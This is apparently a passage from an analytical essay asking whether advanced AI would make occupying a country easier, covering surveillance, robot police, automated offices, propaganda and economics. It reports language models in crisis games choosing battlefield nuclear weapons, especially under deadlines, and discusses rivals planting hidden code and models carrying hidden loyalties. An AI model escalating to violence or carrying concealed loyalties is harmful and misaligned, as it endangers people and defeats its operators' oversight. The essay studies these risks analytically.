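Current systems have probably helped most with finding opponents, as facial recognition in China and Israel's searchable store of phone calls suggest. The lie detectors Aschenbrenner describes would help much more. But nobody has published how accurately any system identifies opponents in an occupied territory, where many people have reason to deceive it. Even if false alarms in the earlier example fell from 1 percent of innocent people to 0.1 percent, the list would still contain about as many innocent people as insurgents.

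Arresting people and guarding places have changed much less. Drones can follow and kill a suspect, and Gartzke noted in 2019 that Israel was already patrolling its borders with remotely controlled vehicles. Patrolling a border fence is much easier than arresting one man in a crowded apartment building without killing his neighbors, and there are only forecasts about machines doing that kind of work.

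Language models can already translate documents, sort files and draft letters, so an occupier might eventually run its tax and licensing offices with few officials. There is no evidence on whether people would bring their disputes to a foreign army's software, or obey its rulings when no official or policeman was there to enforce them.

Aschenbrenner assumes that a ruler could program robot police to obey perfectly. The language models in Payne's crisis games were not that consistent. GPT-5.2 used battlefield nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline, so anyone who had tested it only without a deadline would have badly misjudged it. Crisis games are very different from police work, but robot police could also behave unexpectedly in a real emergency that differed from their tests.

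Weisiger thinks an early military AI might well have blind spots that a determined enemy could find and exploit. Delaney points out that a rival might plant hidden code in a country's AI, or merely claim to have done so, which could be enough to stop the country from trusting the AI with sensitive work.

Guard robots that all ran copies of one model could also fail together. If 60,000 human guards each had a 1 percent chance of refusing an order, about 600 would refuse and the rest would carry on. A 1 percent chance of a fault shared by every robot would be a 1 percent chance of losing the whole force. A ruler would also have to trust whoever built the model, because it could have the hidden loyalties that Davidson and his co-authors describe. An occupier that bought its system abroad could find such loyalties especially hard to detect.

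AI might reduce the damage from resistance if it could persuade people not to resist. But Weisiger expects people to resist harder if they suspect a message is enemy AI propaganda. He also doubts that any message could persuade people to act against their core interests. Persuasion would probably work best where the occupier was offering something people wanted and could believe in, and a well-worded message can't give an occupier a record of keeping its promises.

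Of the problems conquest creates, advanced AI could come closest to eliminating lost output, because it could do the engineering and management that a conqueror can't easily force people to do. But a state with such AI could do the same work at home without conquering anyone. Gartzke makes a similar point about Rome, which might have conquered all of Europe and Asia with modern weapons. Rome would have needed a modern economy to build them, and modern economies generally gain more from trade than from conquest. Land, minerals and security would then be the main reasons to occupy a country.
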